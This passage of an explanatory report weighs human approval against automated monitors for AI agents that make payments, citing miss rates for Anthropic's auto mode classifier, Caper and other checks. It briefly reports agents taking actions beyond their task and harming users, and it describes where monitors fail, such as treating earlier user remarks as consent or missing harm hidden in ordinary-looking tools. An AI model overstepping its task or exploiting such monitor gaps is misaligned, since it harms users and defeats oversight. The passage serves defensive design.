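If two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of bad requests independently, both miss 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4), so on average 1.6 of the ten bad requests would get through instead of four. But two people who read the same misleading screen are not independent, and each may relax because the other is checking. In the worst case, they miss the same requests and the second review adds nothing. None of the experiments above tested a second human approver.

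The company could instead divide the steps between the two people, which is called *separation of duties*. Ben could approve a change of bank details after calling the supplier, and his deputy could approve the first payment to the new account after checking the evidence of that call. A forger would then have to deceive two people doing different things at different times. This doubles the work only when a supplier changes banks, about once a day in the example.

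### Approving plans, batches and reversible actions

People seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect a preference for another approach, so the gap doesn't measure how well people detect danger. Reviewers also can't check details that arrive after they approve a plan. Ben could approve a plan to pay the day's invoices before anyone knows that one of them contains a forged account number.

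Checks partway through a task can catch such details. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared approval at intermediate steps with approval only at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the time to finish a task by 13.5 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. For the example company, a natural point for a check is after the agents have read the invoices and before any money moves.

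Approving payments in batches spares Ben 20 separate interruptions a day. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) argues that asking people to approve each A2A transaction tires them out, and that combining the requests helps. But it also cites research in which errors rose by up to 50 per cent when people repeatedly approved bundled requests. The company can reduce this risk by batching only payments that match its records. A payment to an unfamiliar account should have its own screen, so that Ben doesn't overlook it among 19 ordinary ones.

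For reversible actions, Yan suggests letting the user cancel during a short countdown or undo the action afterwards. This would suit an internal report, but a payment may be impossible to recover. The company could instead delay the first payment to any new account by two days and notify the supplier at its old address. This gives the real supplier a chance to object, even if Ben has been deceived.

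### Letting a model choose what reaches a person

Anthropic's auto mode uses a second model to decide whether each risky action may go ahead. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and the model then reasons about those more carefully. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

| Automated check | Tested on | Bad cases missed | Harmless cases blocked |
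|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first published results | 52 real actions that went too far; 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, first published results | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues' monitor | 120 violations and 120 harmless requests | 11% | 4% |
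| Wu and colleagues' Caper | 102 dangerous coding tasks and 102 harmless copies | 7.8% ended in harm | 1.0% |

Suppose such a model screened the 10,000 invented requests and sent the ones it flagged to Ben. With a miss rate of 17 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, it would send him about 8 bad requests and 40 harmless ones. If he caught 90 per cent of the bad ones, about 2.5 would get through in total, including those the model missed, and he would have to review only about 48 requests.

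That is better than any arrangement in the earlier table, but it is based on only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. All the tests in the table except Hossain and colleagues' involved coding agents. Working with the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic reduced its model's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks from 12 to 7 per cent, which shows that screening can improve but still misses some attacks.

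Screening also can't make up for a careless reviewer. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participants. Those ten included all seven actions that went beyond the task, but the participants blocked only 53.9 per cent of those seven.

Anthropic's model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents a deceived agent's explanations from influencing the model's decision. However, the model's input also doesn't show where a detail such as a job number came from. For Supplier 114, the decision depends on where the account number came from, so the example company would have to supply that information from its own logs. Most of the misses Anthropic examined happened instead because the model detected the danger but wrongly treated something the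 user had said earlier as consent.

Anthropic also checks work that one agent passes to another. The model reviews the task when the lead agent hands it over, because the sub-agent will receive it as if a user had written it. It then reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results go back to the lead agent. The first review can stop the task, but the second only adds a warning. Anthropic gives no separate error rates for these two checks.

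Wu and colleagues' tool, Caper, evaluates commands by their effects instead of their text. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives a model a report of what happened, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects the command. Six existing systems let harm through in at least 35 per cent of the same dangerous tasks, in which the harmful code was hidden inside an ordinary-looking tool. But Caper can reverse only what happens inside the copy, so it keeps the network switched off and can't test actions such as bank transfers.

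### Does frequent approval add safety?

The case against human approval rests mainly on Anthropic's data. In the test with paid testers, the automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the check had allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of this gap. Frequent approval requests can also lead people to switch the checks off, as in the 80 reports of damaged files.

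Some evidence favors human review. In Yan's experiment, having a person approve every action protected best of the three methods, though only slightly better than automated screening. In 14 of 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs when they supervised an agent, though they paid less attention to the rest of the page. People may also know things that no model has been given, such as that a supplier closed last month.

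The two sides disagree partly because they have different reviewers in mind. Anthropic compares its check with users who click through dozens of requests. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. A change of bank details is one such change, because a model can't establish who owns a new account.
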